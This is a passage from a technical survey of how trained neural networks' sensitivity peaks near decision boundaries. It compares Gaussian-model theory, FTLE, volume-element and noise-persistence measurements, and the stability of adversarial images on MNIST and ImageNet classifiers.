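$$\eta(1-p)^2 + (1-\eta)p^2 = \eta(1-\eta) + (p-\eta)^2$$

which is smallest at $p = \eta$. Cross-entropy, the loss $-\log p_y$, has its minimum at the same place. Differentiating the sigmoid then gives the sensitivity of the probability:

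$$\Lambda_p = \alpha\,\eta(1-\eta) = \frac{\alpha}{4}\,\operatorname{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{\alpha r}{2}\right)$$

The function sech is $1/\cosh$, which equals 1 at zero and falls off symmetrically. The sensitivity therefore has a ridge exactly on the boundary, and the stretching direction is perpendicular to the boundary. The ridge is $\alpha/4$ high and drops to half that height at a distance of $1.76/\alpha$, so classes that are better separated relative to their spread have a higher and narrower ridge. Plotted as an exponent, the ridge looks like a tent, because $\log\Lambda_p$ falls by about $\alpha$ per unit of distance once $x$ is well away from the boundary.

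To check the formula, Panahi and colleagues trained a network with four hidden tanh neurons on 20,000 points in the plane. It classified 83.67% of 30,000 test points correctly, against 83.69% for the ideal classifier. Its sensitivity peaked at 0.507, compared with 0.5 from the formula, and the learned and calculated profiles had a correlation of 0.998. Because the data came from the same Gaussians as the formula, this confirms that a small network trained on a finite sample gets close to the ideal, but it is not evidence that real data behave like Gaussians.

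### One step before the sigmoid

If the probability is $1/(1+e^{-\alpha r})$, the logit is $\alpha r$, and its sensitivity is $\alpha$ everywhere. A classifier trained with cross-entropy therefore has a sensitivity ridge when measured at the probability but not when measured at the logit, although both have the same decision boundary.

The result changes if training applies the squared error directly to the logit, with targets of $+1$ and $-1$. The best logit at $x$ is then the average target there:

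$$\ell = \eta - (1-\eta) = 2\eta - 1 = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\alpha r}{2}\right)$$

Its sensitivity is $(\alpha/2)\operatorname{sech}^2(\alpha r/2)$, which is twice that of the probability and peaks in the same place. The network has to produce the S-shaped curve itself, whereas the sigmoid produces it in a classifier trained with cross-entropy.

Setting $\alpha = 2$ gives the two-class example from the background section, whose logit is $2x_1$. Centres at $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ with a standard deviation of 1 would produce this logit. The table shows the same attack with a fourth step, which crosses the boundary.

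| Distance $r$ | Probability of the starting class | Sensitivity of the probability | Sensitivity of the logit, cross-entropy | Sensitivity of the logit, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 2 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 2 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 2 | 0.79 |

The third column has the same shape as in the digit experiment. It starts low, peaks at the boundary, and falls again beyond it. A classifier can produce this shape without any training. For any linear score $w \cdot x + b$, the sensitivity of the probability is $\|w\|\,p(1-p)$, which peaks wherever $p = 1/2$. This holds even if $w$ is random, and it holds along the whole boundary, however far from any data. A peak in probability sensitivity at the crossing is therefore weak evidence that anything the network learned from its training images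 extends to the images on the path.

Flat probabilities beyond the boundary are no better as evidence, because ReLU networks become very confident far from their training data. Hein and colleagues caution that their theorem about this does not directly apply to images, since pixel values are bounded.

Measuring at the logits avoids the sigmoid but introduces an ambiguity when there are more than two classes. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) points out that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax outputs unchanged. This amount can vary with the input, so one could make a classifier's logit Jacobian large near any chosen input without changing any probability. Differences between logits don't have this ambiguity, which is another reason to track the logit margin along an adversarial path instead of all the logits.

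### Unequal spreads

The exact match between peak and boundary depends on the log-odds being equally steep everywhere. In general, with log-odds $L(x)$, the sensitivity of the probability is

$$\|\nabla p\| = p(1-p)\,\|\nabla L\|$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest on the boundary and flat there to first order, so even a slight change in the steepness of $L$ across the boundary moves the peak towards the steeper side. Panahi and colleagues allow curved boundaries but still require $L$ to be $\alpha$ times the signed distance in the surrounding region.

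In *Category learning in deep neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) analysed classes with different spreads using a related measure, the Fisher information about the class, which for two classes is $p(1-p)\|\nabla L\|^2$. It peaks exactly on the boundary if the two Gaussians have the same covariance matrix. If one class is wider in every direction, the peak shifts towards that class. The shift is typically small, but it can be large when that class is much wider.

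One of the cases they plot has centres at $-1$ and $1$ on a line, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The log-odds of the wider class are then

$$L(x) = 0.375x^2 + 1.25x - 0.318$$

The boundary is at 0.24, but the slope of the probability peaks at about 0.58, where the ideal classifier gives the wider class a probability of 63%. The Fisher information peaks at about 0.81. The slope of the logit, $1.25 + 0.75x$, has no peak. It rises steadily along the path from the narrow class through the boundary into the wide one, and falls steadily along the opposite path. The constant logit sensitivity in the table therefore depends on the classes having equal spreads, as does the perfectly centred ridge.

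### Three classes

With three or more classes, the decision boundary can even be a local minimum of the probability sensitivity. Panahi and colleagues place the centres at equal distances $d$ from one another, so that three classes form an equilateral triangle. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the probabilities is the Jacobian of the logits multiplied by the softmax's own matrix of derivatives,

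$$G(p) = \operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

For equally spaced centres, the sensitivity is simply proportional to the largest eigenvalue of $G$:

$$\Lambda_p = \frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma^2}\,\operatorname{eig}_{\max} G(p)$$

Take a boundary point where two classes tie at probability $a$ and the third has the remaining $1-2a$. The largest eigenvalue there is $a$ itself, and the stretching direction points straight across the boundary, as in the two-class case. Whether the sensitivity is highest there is a separate matter. At a distance $s$ from the boundary, with $t = ds/2\sigma^2$, the eigenvalue is

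$$a + \frac{a}{2}\,\psi\, t^2 + \dots, \qquad \psi = -\frac{6a^2 + 3a - 2}{3a - 1}$$

Sensitivity falls on both sides of the boundary if $\psi$ is negative (a ridge) and rises on both sides if $\psi$ is positive (a valley). The sign of $\psi$ changes at $a = (\sqrt{57}-3)/12$, about 0.379.

| Tied classes, each | Third class | $\psi$ | Largest eigenvalue on the boundary | At $t = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
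| 0.35 | 0.30 | 4.3 | 0.350 | 0.383 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.8 | 0.400 | 0.363 |

In the first row, the sensitivity is about 9% higher at $t = 0.5$ than on the boundary, and it falls only further out. Along a path that crosses the boundary at such a point, the sensitivity has two peaks with a shallow dip between them, and the label changes in the dip. Panahi and colleagues believe nobody had reported such a minimum before, even as an observation. They checked the prediction with a network of four hidden neurons, trained on 21,000 points from three classes. Its profiles across the boundary at $a = 0.35$ and $a = 0.40$ showed the predicted valley and ridge.

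The valley is small, though. Along the boundary, $a$ grows from one third at the point where all three classes tie towards one half far away from it. If the centres are two standard deviations apart, $a$ reaches 0.379 only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the triple point. The general formula for more classes gives a similar result. With ten classes, and the eight others sharing the rest equally, the boundary becomes a ridge once the tied classes have more than 0.30 each. So a valley requires the other classes to hold a substantial share of the probability at the crossing. A path from a 9 to a 4 probably crosses where those two digits hold nearly all the probability, which would give a ridge at the softmax. A valley is more likely on a path between less similar digits.

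### The last hidden layer

The layer before the logits can contain sensitivity that never reaches the output. Suppose the logit of a two-class network is $\ell = v \cdot h + \beta$, where $h$ is the list of activations in the last hidden layer, $v$ the list of output weights and $\beta$ a constant. Only movement of $h$ along $v$ changes the logit. Panahi and colleagues therefore distinguish the hidden sensitivity $\Lambda_H$, the largest singular value of the Jacobian of $h$, from the task-visible sensitivity,

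$$\Lambda_T = \frac{\|\nabla \ell\|}{\|v\|} \le \Lambda_H$$

They construct a network in which the two peak in different places. It has two hidden activations, and the output uses only one of them:

$$h = \begin{bmatrix} \tanh(x_1) \\ \tanh(2(x_1 - 1)) \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \ell = \tanh(x_1)$$

The decision boundary is at $x_1 = 0$. The second activation changes fastest at $x_1 = 1$, but its output weight is zero, so

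$$\Lambda_T = \operatorname{sech}^2(x_1), \qquad \Lambda_H = \sqrt{\operatorname{sech}^4(x_1) + 4\operatorname{sech}^4(2(x_1-1))}$$

The following values are for a path that starts at 2 and crosses the boundary:

| $x_1$ | Task-visible sensitivity $\Lambda_T$ | Hidden sensitivity $\Lambda_H$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 2.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.15 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
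| −0.5 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The hidden sensitivity starts small, increases as the path approaches the boundary, and eventually decreases. Storm and colleagues describe their path from a 9 to a 4 in almost the same terms. In this network, however, the peak comes one unit before the label changes and is unrelated to the decision. Determining whether a peak is related to the decision requires the distance between the peak and the label change, which is missing from the digit experiment.

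In a network with ten classes, hidden activations that don't affect whether the network chooses a 4 or a 9 may still help it separate a 3 from an 8. A ridge in the last hidden layer could then be related to a boundary that the path never crosses.

There is a simple condition under which the hidden sensitivity must have its ridge on the boundary. Let $\pi(x)$ be the boundary point nearest to $x$. It is sufficient that, for every $x$ off the boundary,

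$$\Lambda_H(x) < \Lambda_T(\pi(x))$$

Since $\Lambda_T$ never exceeds $\Lambda_H$, the right-hand side is at most $\Lambda_H(\pi(x))$, so the condition can hold only if the hidden sensitivity is lower at $x$ than at the nearest boundary point. The constructed network fails the condition because $\Lambda_H$ is 2.04 at $x_1 = 1$, while $\Lambda_T$ is 1 on the boundary.

This condition is sufficient for a ridge but not necessary. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026, *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*) tested neural ODEs, networks in which a continuous flow replaces the separate layers, and found that the ridges coincided with the decision boundaries. The two often coincide in small examples, but the constructed network proves that they don't always.

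### Creating a hidden ridge by fine-tuning

Panahi and colleagues turned the condition into a training method and tried it on the two-moons problem, a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. They trained a network with four layers of four neurons on cross-entropy for 500 epochs, then made two copies. They trained one copy on cross-entropy for another 1,000 epochs and added three penalties for the other. The first penalizes task-visible sensitivity that does not fall off quickly enough away from the boundary, the second penalizes invisible sensitivity, and the third penalizes changes in the logits, which keeps the boundary in place.

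They then compared the hidden sensitivity at each of 4,813 test points with its value at the nearest boundary point. In the copy trained further with cross-entropy, it was higher at the test point in 924 cases, or 19.2%. So ordinary training also produces hidden sensitivity away from the boundary, as in the constructed network. The fine-tuned copy had only 6 such cases, all very close to the boundary. Accuracy was practically the same, 96.94% for ordinary training and 96.96% for fine-tuning.

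The penalty on the task-visible sensitivity stayed at zero throughout the recorded fine-tuning, so the improvement must have come mainly from suppressing the invisible part, which was the misleading part in the constructed example. Two networks can therefore make nearly the same decisions with very different hidden profiles.

Panahi and colleagues also report that fine-tuning made the network more robust, citing a rise in the median estimated distance to the boundary from 0.95 to 2.18. This conclusion is doubtful because their first-order estimate assumes a constant slope. That assumption fails for a method that lowers the sensitivity away from the boundary but leaves it high on the boundary.

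The error can be large. In the two-class example, the logit trained with squared error is 0.905 at a distance of 1.5 from the decision boundary, and its slope is 0.181. Dividing the logit by its slope gives an estimated distance of 5.0, more than three times the true one. For the logit trained with cross-entropy, which has the same decision boundary, the estimate is exact. Since the fine-tuning deliberately preserved the logits, the true distances probably changed much less than the estimates. Attacking both copies would test this, but the paper reports no such attack.

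### From Gaussians to handwritten digits

Storm and colleagues took the exponent at the last hidden layer, so only the weaker, conditional results about hidden layers apply to their profile.

Those results give no reason to expect a ridge in a network with a softmax output, which is normally trained with cross-entropy. For two Gaussian classes with equal spread, cross-entropy makes the logit's slope constant, so $\Lambda_T$ is constant too. The sufficient condition can then never hold, because it requires $\Lambda_H(x)$ to be smaller than $\Lambda_T(\pi(x)) = \Lambda_T(x)$, and $\Lambda_H(x)$ cannot be smaller than $\Lambda_T(x)$. Any ridge in the last hidden layer would have to come entirely from sensitivity that the output does not use.

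The theorem about squared error does not explain the ridge in the circle problem. Storm and colleagues used that loss, but their output neuron applied tanh before they computed the error. In the Gaussian model, the sum entering that neuron would be $\alpha r/2$, which again has a constant slope. The ridges in both experiments must therefore have causes that the Gaussian model leaves out.

Overlap between the classes is one likely cause. In the Gaussian examples, even the ideal classifier gets about one point in six wrong, and this overlap makes the true probability change gradually. The circle problem has no overlap, and the correct output jumps from $-1$ to $1$. Handwritten digits overlap very little, judging by accuracies close to 99%. When a network can separate the training classes completely, cross-entropy keeps falling as the logits grow, so there is no finite best logit to calculate.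 The profile between the classes then depends on the architecture, the spacing of the training points and when training stops. The tanh neurons also matter because their outputs are bounded, so with finite output weights the logit cannot be linear over the whole input space and has to flatten out somewhere.

A more serious limitation is that the Gaussian model has no region without data. The theorems equate the network with the true class probabilities only where inputs occur with positive density. A Gaussian has positive density everywhere, so enough samples will cover every part of the boundary. But if adversarial images lie where natural images practically never occur, the training loss does not determine what the network does there. The calculated profiles are therefore of little help in judging whether the pattern on the training images extends to perturbed copies, although they can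 show that a rise and fall is unsurprising in one layer and informative in another.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal offer a reason to expect a hidden ridge even with cross-entropy, but it also applies only where there are data. They assume that the hidden activations are slightly noisy, in which case a wide layer loses a small part, $\Delta I$, of the information that the relevant feature of the input carries about the class:

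$$\Delta I \approx \tfrac12\,\big\langle F_{\text{class}} / F_{\text{hidden}} \big\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for an average over the data. $F_{\text{class}}$ is the Fisher information about the class, which is large near the boundary, and $F_{\text{hidden}}$ measures how strongly the noisy activations respond to a small change in the feature. To keep $\Delta I$ small, the hidden layer has to be sensitive where the class changes quickly. But the average covers only inputs that occur, so a lack of sensitivity where there are no data does not increase $\Delta I$.

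They tested the prediction on digits, using a network with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons and noise in the last hidden layer. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to generate 31 images that change gradually from a 4 to a 9. Averaged over ten training runs, the sensitivity of the last hidden layer after training was highest where the predicted digit changed. A sequence from a 1 to a 7 gave the same result, as did a network with four hidden layers.

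This is evidence for a hidden ridge between the same two digits as in the adversarial experiment, in a network with a different activation function. Unlike the FTLE, however, their measure depends on the noise and covers only movement along the sequence instead of the most sensitive direction. That may be why they found a peak in a wide, shallow network, where Storm and colleagues would have expected the exponent to be nearly uniform. The autoencoder also kept every image on the path close to a plausible digit, which an adversarial attack does not do.

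## Paths between natural images compared with paths to adversarial images

The sequence that Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal generated from a 4 to a 9 ends at an image that looks like a 9. An adversarial path ends at an image that the network assigns to the new class but a person would still assign to the old one. On the adversarial path from a 9 to a 4, the FTLE was low again beyond the boundary, much as it is at the centre of a digit cluster. The attack may therefore have carried the image to the region where the real 4s lie. One way to check is to compare such paths with paths that end at a real image of the other class.

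### The volume element

Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, studied paths between real images. Their measure of sensitivity combines all input directions, whereas the FTLE uses only the most sensitive one. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of a hidden layer's activations. A tiny change $\delta$ to the input moves the activations by a distance whose square is

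$$\|J\delta\|^2 = \delta^\top g\,\delta, \qquad g = J^\top J$$

The matrix $g$ is the metric that the network induces on input space. It gives the length of every small step as measured in the hidden layer. A small cube of inputs around $x$ changes its volume by the factor

$$\sqrt{\det g} = \sigma_1 \sigma_2 \cdots \sigma_d$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $J$ and $d$ is the number of input dimensions. This factor is the volume element. If the layer has fewer neurons than the input has dimensions, some singular values are necessarily zero, and Zavatone-Veth and colleagues multiply only the others.

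The volume element and the FTLE do not necessarily peak at the same points. In the plane, singular values of 5 and 0.2 leave the area unchanged, although a change in the stretching direction grows fivefold. In 784 dimensions, raising every singular value by 1% barely changes the largest one but multiplies their product by about 2,400.

Before training, the volume element of a very wide network has nothing to do with the classes. Take one hidden layer of $n$ neurons, each computing $\phi(w_j \cdot x + b_j)/\sqrt{n}$. The metric is then an average over the neurons:

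$$g(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \phi'(w_j \cdot x + b_j)^2\, w_j w_j^\top$$

The initial weights come from a Gaussian distribution that favours no direction. As $n$ grows, the average settles at its expected value, and the only direction that can still matter is the direction of $x$ itself. The metric must therefore have the form

$$g(x) = a(\|x\|)\, I + b(\|x\|)\, x x^\top$$

with two functions $a$ and $b$ of the input's length. Its determinant depends on that length alone, so two images of equal length have the same volume element even if one is a clear 7 and the other is on a decision boundary. Deep random networks of infinite width have the same symmetry. Very wide networks can also learn with almost no change to their hidden layers, in which case the symmetry survives training. This may be part of the reason why the ridges faded as Storm and colleagues widened their networks.

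### What training does to lines between images

To see how training breaks the symmetry, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues trained networks to classify points in a square, divided into two classes by a wavy line. The networks had one hidden layer of 5, 20 or 250 neurons. At first, the peaks of the volume element had no clear relation to the task, but as the networks learned the boundary, peaks developed near it. The ridge followed the wave poorly with 5 neurons but was clear with 250.

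Storm and colleagues had found that greater width erases ridges. Both results can be right, because one concerns the product of the singular values and the other concerns the largest singular value, and the networks and their training also differed. But wide networks evidently do not always have uniform geometry. The two studies agree about depth. In a network with three hidden layers, the contrast between the boundary and its surroundings increased from layer to layer.

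For MNIST, the researchers trained a network with a single hidden layer of 2,000 neurons to more than 95% accuracy. They then blended pairs of digits pixel by pixel,

$$x(t) = (1-t)\,x_1 + t\,x_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

and computed the volume element along the line. Before training, it varied without clear structure. Afterwards, on the line from a 7 to a 6, it was largest near the middle, roughly where the predicted digit changed, and tapered off towards both ends. The lines from a 1 to a 5 and from a 1 to a 6 looked similar. In the triangle between a 7, a 6 and a 1, the volume element was large near the centre, where several boundaries meet.

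The image halfway along such a line is two faint digits on top of each other, which nobody would write. The network was not trained on anything like it, which is also true of the images on an adversarial path. The far end is a real digit, so low sensitivity there is no more surprising than at the start, and it shows little about unfamiliar inputs.

A 34-layer residual network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 92% accuracy gave similar profiles on lines such as the one from a horse to a frog, though Zavatone-Veth and colleagues describe the pattern as less clear than for digits. As a control, they also looked at regions between images of the same class. The volume element varied only slightly between three frogs, all of which the network classified correctly. Between three aeroplanes, the network misclassified part of the region as a ship, and the volume element rose near this false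 boundary. So the volume element is larger near the network's own boundaries, even wrong ones. This is relevant to adversarial paths because an attack also crosses a boundary where a person would not draw one.

As a first step beyond straight lines and triangles, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues used ambiguous digits from a generative model. For a network trained only on ordinary MNIST, the volume element was larger on average at the ambiguous digits than at clean test digits. The difference was statistically significant for each digit they tested (0, 7 and 9). These images were new to the network but still looked like digits, so the result is some evidence that the pattern holds for unseen inputs near the data manifold. The researchers call for a more rigorous investigation.

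Results were mixed for self-supervised networks, which learn features without labels. A simple classifier trained on these features supplies the decision boundaries. The volume element again rose at the boundaries with one self-supervised method, Barlow Twins, but dipped there with another, SimCLR. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues suspect that straight-line distance is the wrong measure for SimCLR, which places its features on a sphere. If so, whether the volume element rises or dips at a boundary depends partly on how one measures distance in the hidden layer.

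Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2026) republished the study as *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?*, with the same main claims. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's 2025 measurements on generated digits agree with the study, but a network that Panahi and colleagues constructed in 2026 shows that its findings do not hold for every network. None of this work measures the volume element along a path to an adversarial image.

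### Measuring stability with random noise

A different kind of test compares the two destinations directly. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, add Gaussian noise to an image many times and count how many of the noisy copies keep its class. An image $x$ is $(\gamma, \sigma)$-stable if

$$P\big[C(x') = C(x)\big] \ge \gamma, \qquad x' \sim N(x, \sigma^2 I)$$

where $C$ is the classifier and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel. The $\gamma$-persistence of the image is the largest $\sigma$ up to which it remains stable. Bell and colleagues mostly use $\gamma = 0.7$. They call this choice arbitrary and report similar behaviour near the boundary for 0.8 and 0.9. For an adversarial image, the class in question is the wrong one that the network assigns to it.

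They estimate persistence by bisection. The algorithm starts with noise levels of 0.5 and 1.5. It halves the lower level or doubles the upper one until the share of copies that keep their class is above 0.7 at the lower level and below 0.7 at the upper. It then tests the midpoint, replaces one of the two levels with it, and repeats until the share is close enough to 0.7.

Suppose the only boundary near an image is flat and 1 unit away. The share of copies that keep their class is then $\Phi(1/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

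| Noise $\sigma$ | Share that keeps its class | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.977 | Keep as the lower level |
| 1.5 | 0.748 | Still too high, so double |
| 3.0 | 0.631 | Keep as the upper level |
| 1.75 | 0.716 | Raise the lower level |
| 2.375 | 0.663 | Reduce the upper level |
| 2.063 | 0.686 | Reduce the upper level |
| 1.906 | 0.700 | Stop |

Near a single flat boundary, persistence is 1.91 times the distance to the boundary, in any number of dimensions and on either side. Along a path across such a boundary, persistence would therefore fall to zero at the crossing and then rise at the same rate. A lopsided profile indicates that the boundary is not flat or that other boundaries are close by.

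### How stable adversarial images are

Bell and colleagues trained networks of various sizes on MNIST and attacked each by using L-BFGS, an optimisation method, to find small perturbations. For each network, they averaged the persistence of 300 natural and 300 adversarial images. In these selected results, the attack size is the length of the perturbation divided by $\sqrt{784}$, which puts it on the same scale as $\sigma$.

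| Network | Test accuracy (%) | Attack size | Persistence, natural | Persistence, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer, light weight penalty | 92.09 | 0.123 | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| Single layer, heavy weight penalty | 86.89 | 0.278 | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 | 97.31 | 0.086 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 | 97.61 | 0.087 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, 32 channels | 98.96 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.084 |
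| Convolutional, 512 channels | 99.22 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.093 |

In the convolutional networks with 4 to 512 channels, natural images were between 5 and 13 times as persistent as adversarial ones. In the larger networks, noise about the same size as the attack was enough to push the share below 0.7. An adversarial image in these networks is clearly not in the same position as a natural image of the class the network assigns it.

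In the single-layer networks the order was reversed, with adversarial images more persistent than natural ones. Attacks on these networks needed larger perturbations, which may have moved the images further past the boundary. The value of 12.22 probably depends mostly on which class the network assigns to pure noise, because noise that strong would obscure any digit on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

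The fully connected networks with two hidden layers are the most similar to Storm and colleagues' digit network, which is also fully connected but much deeper and narrower. In these networks, the adversarial images were only 14% and 23% less persistent than the natural ones. In another fully connected network, with hidden layers of 100 and 20 neurons, Bell and colleagues used the iterative sign method to perturb 200 digits towards each of the nine other classes. The resulting 1,800 adversarial images tended to be significantly less persistent than 1,800 natural ones. It is therefore hard to predict from the table how stable the perturbed 9 was.

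The ImageNet experiments used photographs of goldfinches and two pre-trained convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG16, both about a decade old at the time. The attacks targeted 28 randomly selected classes, and the results are averaged over the successful attacks.

| Network | Persistence, natural | Persistence, adversarial | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0155 | 0.0049 | 3.2 |
| VGG16 | 0.0146 | 0.0011 | 13 |

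The ratios are more useful than the absolute values, because the article's plots for single photographs use noise levels of up to 2 and may be on a different scale. The comparison also uses only the goldfinches from which the attacks started as natural images. Judging whether an attacked goldfinch resembles real members of its new class would require measuring the persistence of those members too. If the network were less stable for indigo buntings than for goldfinches, for instance, some of the difference would not be due to the attack. This problem affects the MNIST results less, because the natural digits came from more than one class.

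Bell and colleagues also measured persistence in VGG16 along one straight line from an image of a goldfinch to an adversarial image that the network classified as an indigo bunting. Persistence dropped sharply near the point where the label changed. If the boundary there were flat, persistence would have been the same at equal distances on either side. They infer that the boundary curves in favour of the goldfinch class.

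Such a drop can arise, for example, if the adversarial class occupies a 60-degree wedge in the plane and the path enters it at the tip. Just before the tip, at least five sixths of the noisy copies stay in the original class, however strong the noise, so the share never falls below the 70% threshold. Just past the tip, slight noise moves most copies out of the wedge. The persistence therefore falls from unlimited to nearly zero at the single point where the label changes.

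As more noise was added to copies of the adversarial bunting, the goldfinch label returned over a short range of noise levels, and then other classes replaced it. In some other examples, the original class never became dominant again. The region around an adversarial image can therefore contain several classes, which a path between two endpoints would not reveal.

A line between two natural images ends at a natural image, so persistence has to return to a natural image's level by the far end. In *Persistent Classification*, later published in *Statistical Analysis and Data Mining*, Bell and colleagues mention sharp drops on lines of both kinds, but the main text gives no values for lines between natural images. It would be useful to know how soon persistence recovers after the line crosses the decision boundary. If it stayed low for most of the remaining distance, low persistence just past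 the boundary would be normal, and the adversarial images might be unstable mainly because the attack stopped early.

### Angles at the boundary

The drop in persistence led Bell and colleagues to measure the angle at which lines cross the boundary. They located the crossing point on a line to machine precision by bisection. They then scattered 5,000 points around it, with a standard deviation of $10^{-6}$, and attacked each point until it crossed the boundary. Bisection along these attack paths gave 5,000 boundary points. These points are so close together that they lie nearly in a plane, and the direction in which they vary least is approximately perpendicular to the boundary.

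Lines between two test images tended to cross the boundary obliquely. Lines from a test image to an adversarial image did too, but at angles closer to a right angle. The article shows the angles as histograms and does not give averages.

Some of this follows from geometry. In 784 dimensions, a random direction typically makes an angle of only about 2 degrees with a flat boundary, because only one of the 784 dimensions is perpendicular to it. Lines between natural images are not random, but nothing makes them perpendicular to the boundary either. An attack follows gradients that lower the score of one class relative to another, so it should cross the boundary at a steeper angle.

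When a line crosses the boundary at a shallow angle, the distance along the line can also greatly overstate the starting image's distance to the boundary. If a line crosses a flat boundary after 5 units at an angle of 10 degrees, the starting image is only 0.87 units from the nearest boundary point. The line between two natural images can therefore suggest a much wider margin than an attack would find.

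Bell and colleagues also found that the gradients used in training and in attacks were not perpendicular to the boundary. The gradient of the difference between two logits is perpendicular to the boundary where they tie, because the boundary is the surface on which that difference is zero. The gradient of the loss also includes contributions from the other classes, which can tilt it away from the perpendicular.

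They suggest that oblique boundaries may be related to adversarial vulnerability. However, the angle alone cannot explain why adversarial images are so unstable, because points at equal distances on either side of a flat boundary have equal persistence, whatever the angle of the crossing. The shape of the region beyond the boundary must also matter.

### Loss gradients at adversarial images

Sensitivity at the end of an adversarial path also depends on where the attack stops. Li, Wang and Wu (2020), in *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, compared the Euclidean norm of the loss gradient at clean and adversarial images, computing the loss as though the predicted class were correct. For attacks that keep the Euclidean length of the perturbation small (L2 attacks), the norm was far larger at adversarial images than at clean ones on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. For attacks that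 limit the change to each pixel (L∞ attacks), they found no clear separation.

The size of the gradient in the two-class case explains why. With $p$ for the probability of the predicted class $a$ and $b$ for the other class,

$$\|\nabla \ell\| = (1-p)\,\|\nabla z_a - \nabla z_b\|$$

An L2 attack that minimizes the perturbation stops just past the boundary, where $p$ might be 0.55, compared with 0.999 at a clean image. The factor $1-p$ is then 450 times as large at the adversarial image, even if the slope of the logits is the same at both. So the result mainly shows that L2 attacks stop close to the boundary, and does not show a ridge at the logits or in a hidden layer.

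An L∞ attack need not stop at the boundary, because it can use the full change allowed per pixel. Li and colleagues attribute the missing separation to such images usually ending up far from the boundary, where the network is confident again and the loss gradient is small. By this measure, too, sensitivity can be low at both ends of a path that crosses a boundary.

The researchers built a detector for adversarial images based on the gradient difference, but had to add a second one, which examines the pixels directly, to catch L∞ attacks. They also used the detector to test how fragile successful attacks were. Every adversarial image from the DeepFool attack initially succeeded against VGG11, another convolutional network. After the researchers zeroed the 5% of pixels to which the detector was most sensitive, only 63.7% of the images still succeeded.

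### Low sensitivity without stability

An image can have a small derivative and still be unstable under noise because the derivative describes only an infinitesimal neighbourhood. In the invented example with a flat boundary 1 unit away, the image had a persistence of 1.91. Suppose another image lies at the centre of a ball of radius 1, and every point outside the ball belongs to other classes. The nearest boundary is again 1 unit away, and the derivative at the centre can be just as small. But in 784 dimensions, noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ moves an image by about $28\sigma$, so noisy copies leave the ball once $\sigma$ exceeds about 0.035. The second image is therefore about 54 times less persistent than the first.

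The difference is how many directions lead out of the class. Near a single flat boundary, only one of the noise's 784 components, the one perpendicular to the boundary, can move the image across it. Inside the ball, all 784 push the image outwards. The Jacobian at the centre contains no information about where the ball ends.

The published measurements are compatible with this picture for L∞ attacks. Li and colleagues tested several attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including projected gradient descent, and found that the L∞ images had loss gradients like those of clean images. Bell and colleagues found that ImageNet images from the same kind of attack were 3 times less persistent than natural ones in AlexNet and 12 times less persistent in VGG16. But the two studies used different networks and datasets, and the network's confidence alone also makes the loss gradient small. Measuring the FTLE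 and the persistence at the same images would give stronger evidence.

The low FTLE at the end of the path from the 9 to the 4 does not show whether the perturbed 9 has a wide margin on all sides, as a typical real 4 presumably does, or is in a narrow part of the region that the network classifies as 4. The FTLE could be low in either case, because the layers pull inputs in the same basin together. To tell the two cases apart, one could compare the persistence of the perturbed 9 in the original network with that of real 4s that are equally far from the boundary along a line from a 9.

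## Sensitivity near and away from training points, and its relation to test error

The path from the 9 to the 4 starts at a training image, where the FTLE is small. Low sensitivity around training images seems to be common. Novak, Bahri and colleagues reported it in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, a 2018 study of thousands of fully connected networks, and found that the networks were much more sensitive between training images. Sensitivity measured at the training images is therefore a poor estimate of sensitivity elsewhere. It may still help to predict the error on new images from the same distribution, because these tend to lie in regions similar to those around the training images.

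### Loops through the training images

Novak and colleagues used two measures of sensitivity. One is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities, that is, after the softmax. If $\delta$ is Gaussian noise with a tiny variance $\varepsilon$ in each pixel, the probabilities $p$ change on average by

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|p(x+\delta) - p(x)\|^2 \approx \varepsilon\,\|J(x)\|_F^2$$

so this norm reflects the average response to random noise.

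The other measure counts how often neurons in a ReLU network switch between passing on their signal and outputting zero as the input changes. Because ReLU networks are piecewise linear, the logits are an affine function of the input as long as no neuron switches, and their Jacobian stays constant. Novak and colleagues moved the input around a closed loop in about a million steps and counted the switches. A high count means that the Jacobian changes often, but the Jacobian need not be large.

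They trained a network with 20 layers of 200 neurons on MNIST 128 times and measured both quantities along three kinds of ellipse.

| Ellipse | Images on it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Noise about as bright and varied as the digits | Uniform |
| Through three training digits of different classes | The digits, and blends of different digits | Low near the digits, high in between |
| Through three training digits of the same class | The digits, and blends of the same digit | Low near the digits, and lower in between than for different classes |

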